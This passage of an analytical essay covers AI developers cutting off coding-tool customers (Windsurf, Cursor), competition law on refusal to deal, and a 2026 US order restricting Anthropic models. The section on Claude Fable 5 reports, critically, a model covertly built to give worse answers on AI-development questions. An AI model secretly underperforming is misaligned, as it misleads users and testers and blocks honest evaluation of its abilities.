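In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a new agreement to test each other's AI. According to Ehsan, who relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting, the plan reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that lawyers may have worried about showing a competitor where a model fails, and about liability if a company released a model after a competitor had warned it of a danger in writing. These concerns are plausible, but there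 is no evidence that they or the events of 2025 ended the talks. The contract negotiations suggest that Nulty's promise had not led to a regular programme of mutual testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still in contact about safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Two US senators had proposed a narrow exemption from competition law so that AI companies could share information about certain dangers, but Lehane saw no need for one. His reported remarks did not mention access to Claude.

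## What withdrawing access can and cannot achieve

### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

In August 2026, a year after the Windsurf cutoff, OpenAI announced a similar one for Cursor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had by then taken over xAI. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

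OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it made the decision because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of misusing its models.

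| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reports that OpenAI would buy it | SpaceX's completed purchase |
| Ground in the contract | None made public | Change-of-control clause in a custom contract |
| Notice | Fewer than five days | 76 days |
| New models | No direct access to Claude 4 at launch | No supply of GPT-6 Astra or later models |
| Dependence on the supplier | Heavy: Windsurf recommended Claude to its users | Light: about 5% of user traffic, by Cursor's count |

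OpenAI had a clearer right to act than Anthropic appeared to have in 2025. Its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and it waited until the purchase had closed. It also gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

However, part of the Cursor cutoff took effect immediately, because OpenAI refused to supply new models in the meantime. By 4 September GitHub (2026) was offering GPT-6 Astra on several of Copilot's paid plans. Cursor was therefore behind a direct competitor more than two months before the planned shutoff, much as Windsurf had been after the Claude 4 launch.

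The 5% figure comes from Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, who had reason to play down the loss. A model with a small share of traffic may also matter a lot to the customers who choose it. Even so, Cursor probably relied much less on OpenAI than Windsurf had on Anthropic.

Shah and Kalia, in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, report that Truell said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. On a help page for Cursor users, OpenAI described 12 November as a proposed date and said Cursor might end access sooner. In late October, OpenAI still planned to cut off its models on that date, according to the Korean news report *커서는 11월 12일 오픈AI 모델 끊기고, 코덱스는 월 20달러에 GPT-6.1 쓴다* (송, 2026). Neither company appears to have announced since then whether the shutoff took place.

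### Anthropic's continued supply to Cursor

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor. That is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's 2025 remark that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Cursor now belonged to the developer of the Grok models, and the sale was complete, not just rumoured. Anthropic had cut off xAI's engineers in January 2026 after finding that they were using Claude through Cursor, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), a commentary on a site backed by a content-marketing firm.

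Anthropic has not explained the difference. One likely reason is revenue, since State of AI describes Claude as the most heavily used family of models in Cursor. Another is that Anthropic had become a customer of SpaceX. Anthropic said it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, in a post quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. The two companies were also exploring data centres in space, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Market research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) considers access to Colossus 1 a plausible reason for Anthropic to keep supplying Cursor.

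Kaplan also cited scarce capacity and a preference for lasting partnerships in 2025, and these reasons fit both decisions better. Anthropic was short of capacity, which Windsurf used and Cursor's new owner provided. A prospective sale to a competitor explains why Anthropic singled out Windsurf, but the Cursor case suggests that Anthropic will tolerate a competitor as a customer's owner when it has enough to gain. Anthropic may also have seen OpenAI as a much more dangerous competitor than xAI.

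### Why a cutoff may not work

A cutoff does the most harm when the customer has no good substitute, and by 2026 Cursor had several. One was its own model, Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer scored 63 on an index of coding-agent benchmarks when run in Cursor's command-line tool. Claude Code scored 67 with Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored 65 with GPT-5.5, both at very high reasoning settings. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division also jointly released Grok 4.5 in July, and Cursor offered it on every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

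Withdrawing access can also encourage a customer to develop a replacement. When xAI's engineers lost Claude, a co-founder told them that productivity would suffer and that xAI would speed up work on its own coding models, State of AI reported. Cursor's employees were already very worried about dependence after the Windsurf cutoff, and Claude Code's success added to the pressure, according to The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*. That account summarizes other outlets' reporting, so it is weak evidence of why Cursor decided to build models.

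Customers can often reach the same model another way. Cursor's users could keep using OpenAI's models with their own API keys, through a provider such as Amazon Bedrock, or by installing OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor. But personal keys and outside providers work only for chat and agent tasks on the user's own machine, not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents, or Cursor's command-line tool. The cutoff would therefore make Cursor less convenient without removing OpenAI's models from it, and some users would probably move to Codex.

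These routes also limit how well a cutoff can prevent distillation. IDC argues that Cursor could produce a large, concentrated set of OpenAI's answers on debugging, code review and other tasks that would be valuable for training Grok. It expects personal keys to make misuse easier to trace, because each user has a direct contract with OpenAI. But the answers would still appear in an editor that SpaceX owns, and OpenAI could not tell from its own logs whether the editor recorded them.

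A supplier also cannot take back what a customer has already learned or saved. The customer may have put answers in a training set or used generated code in a finished product, and its engineers will remember which tests their own model failed. OpenAI and Cursor had worked together for nearly four years before the notice. If Cursor saved any answers from OpenAI's models in that time, ending the contract would not delete them, though OpenAI could still sue over forbidden use.

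Forbidden use is hard to detect because a request to fix a bug looks much the same whether the code belongs to a payroll system or to a rival's training software. xAI's engineers used Claude through Cursor, so their requests were mixed in with those of ordinary programmers. In its public case against xAI, OpenAI relied on Musk's testimony and presented no usage records.

Keeping customers' data for longer makes detection easier, but customers may object. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ended the option of no data storage and began storing data for 30 days for trust and safety reasons, 卜 reports in *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Some companies feared that Anthropic would use the data to develop competing products. Anthropic replied that its employees could not read the stored conversations and that it had promised not to train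 models on them.

A cutoff loses the supplier revenue and may lose it the trust of other customers. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure. Anthropic had its own dispute over trust in April 2026, when it launched Claude Design. Many people in the industry saw the product as a challenge to Anthropic's partner Figma, which makes design software, and Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, complained that Anthropic had not been consistently candid. According to 卜, several start-up founders concluded that Anthropic might compete with them at any time and began moving to cheaper open-weight models. The launch of Claude Design did not involve a cutoff, but customers who see their supplier as a competitor have more reason to fear one.

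### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A developer can also leave every customer's access in place and restrict what a model will help with. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it had designed the model to give worse answers to some questions about AI development and had not told users. Researchers called the practice anticompetitive and said it prevented an objective assessment of the model's abilities.

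The complaint about assessment is persuasive, because a tester who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or is withholding it. An engineer may also waste days on bad advice, whereas an open refusal at least lets the user try another model. Secrecy helps the developer, because people who don't know about a limit won't look for a way around it, but it also misleads legitimate users.

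Anthropic apologized and disclosed the limits, but continued to refuse requests that its systems flagged. A spokesman said the aim was to stop foreign adversaries from using the models to create serious security risks. That may be true, but a commercial motive would lead to much the same rule, since information that helps an adversary build a powerful model also helps a competitor. The limits also affected academics and small companies that posed neither a security risk nor a competitive threat. The limits would not have stopped a competitor from using Claude for ordinary programming, as Anthropic had accused OpenAI of doing in 2025.

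### Refusal to deal in competition law

In the United States, a company may generally choose its customers. The Supreme Court recognized this freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), except where a company intends to create or maintain a monopoly. A plaintiff suing under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolization, must show that the supplier has monopoly power or, in an attempt case, a dangerous probability of getting it. The plaintiff must also show that the refusal was exclusionary and not merely harmful to the customer.

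The best-known successful case is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of liability. A federal appeals court applied the same approach to software in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), after Microsoft withdrew programming interfaces that it had earlier shared with Novell. Novell lost because it could not show that Microsoft had given up profits in a way that made sense only as a means of harming competition.

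Facebook's restrictions on rival apps resemble Anthropic's competing-use clause more closely. For several years Facebook barred apps from using its API if they duplicated its core functions, and in 2013 it stopped Vine, Twitter's video app, from using the API to find a user's friends. The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in 2020. In 2021 Judge Boasberg ruled that even a monopolist may have a general policy of refusing API access to competitors. He accepted that revoking a particular competitor's existing access might be unlawful, but found that the revocations in the case were too old to justify an injunction. In 2022 he let a revised complaint about Facebook's acquisitions proceed without the API claims. In 2023 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a parallel suit by a group of states.

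Windsurf could have argued that, like the plaintiff in *Aspen Skiing*, it had lost existing access, and that it had offered to pay for all the capacity it needed. But Anthropic competed with OpenAI, Google and others, so monopoly power would have been very hard to prove. Anthropic could also have pointed to its shortage of capacity. And unlike the defendant in *Aspen Skiing*, it kept selling at its ordinary prices to Windsurf's users, who could use their own API keys. OpenAI would have had an even weaker case, since it had strong models of its own.

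European law is somewhat more favourable to complainants. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Under *Bronner* (1998), a company refused access to a facility must show that it cannot do without the facility, that the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company, and that there is no objective justification. If the refusal concerns intellectual property, courts have also asked whether it prevents a new product that consumers want. Existing customers have stronger protection. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the Court of Justice ruled against a dominant supplier of a raw material that stopped supplying a drug maker after deciding to make the drug itself.

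The court relaxed the *Bronner* test in 2025 in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to support an app for charging electric cars. The court ruled that this kind of refusal can be abusive even if the app could survive without access, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use. Google could still justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security. A toolmaker might argue that Anthropic also built its API for outside developers, but would first have to prove that Anthropic was dominant.

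Europe's rules on switching cloud providers give little help to customers who lose access to a model. Since September 2025 the rules have let cloud customers leave on two months' notice, but The Next Web points out that they do not protect a customer whose provider withdraws service. It is also unsettled whether they cover model APIs.

Those who think suppliers should be free to choose their customers argue that a developer will invest less in a model if it must share the model with competitors. A court that ordered supply would also have to set the price, the capacity and the rules on distillation, and then supervise them for years. Toolmakers can reply that developers invited them to build products on these APIs and then entered the same market. A cutoff also harms programmers who had no say in the contract. Because other models are available, a general duty to supply is hard to justify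 for now, but a minimum notice period for established customers would burden suppliers much less and would have helped Windsurf.

Regulators have expressed concern about access but have not called for such a duty. In a joint statement in July 2024, the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Justice Department and the FTC endorsed fair dealing, interoperability and choice in AI markets. The statement created no new legal obligations, but the four authorities warned that they would closely examine claims that interoperability must come at the expense of privacy or security.

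### Safety and commercial control

OpenAI gave a safety reason as well as a contractual one for dropping Cursor. It wrote that more capable models brought greater responsibility to ensure that customers used Astra within its terms. According to State of AI, OpenAI had said three weeks earlier that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework. Yet a week after notifying Cursor, it let GitHub offer Astra to Copilot's customers. The model's danger therefore cannot fully explain the decision, and OpenAI's distrust of SpaceX must have mattered too.

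That distrust could still be a legitimate safety concern. A toolmaker sends many people's requests through one account, so the developer depends on the toolmaker to help identify someone preparing a cyberattack. But a developer can make the same argument about any competitor it does not want to supply. The argument is more convincing if the developer also refuses customers who pose a similar risk but do not compete with it. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf does not meet this standard, and Anthropic did not cite safety as a reason for it.

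Independent researchers are especially vulnerable to losing access. Their tests often use harmful prompts that look like misuse, and they may publish results that embarrass the developer. After its dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI obtained at least a public promise of continued access for evaluation, and it had models to offer in return. A small research group has much less bargaining power. Developers could reduce the risk by publishing criteria for research access and letting someone outside the commercial team hear appeals.

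### The US government's order of June 2026

Governments can also use a developer's control over access. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that enforcing a nationality rule selectively on a shared cloud service was impractical, and that the order was apparently the first export control on specific AI models.

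Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company said its own tests had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It obeyed the order but disagreed that such a finding should lead to recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

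More than 170 technology executives objected that the order deprived cybersecurity defenders of their best tools, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch", and President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risks, called the order hasty and asked for clearer regulation so that safety would not depend on one company's goodwill.

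The order shows that control over an API can be effective in an emergency, because Anthropic could withdraw both models worldwide within hours. That would have been impossible with open weights. But the government could not use that control precisely, and a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. By 2 July Anthropic had restored the model and GitHub Copilot was offering it, according to a headline on the Chinese news site that published 卜's article. It is unclear what Anthropic or the government agreed to for its return.
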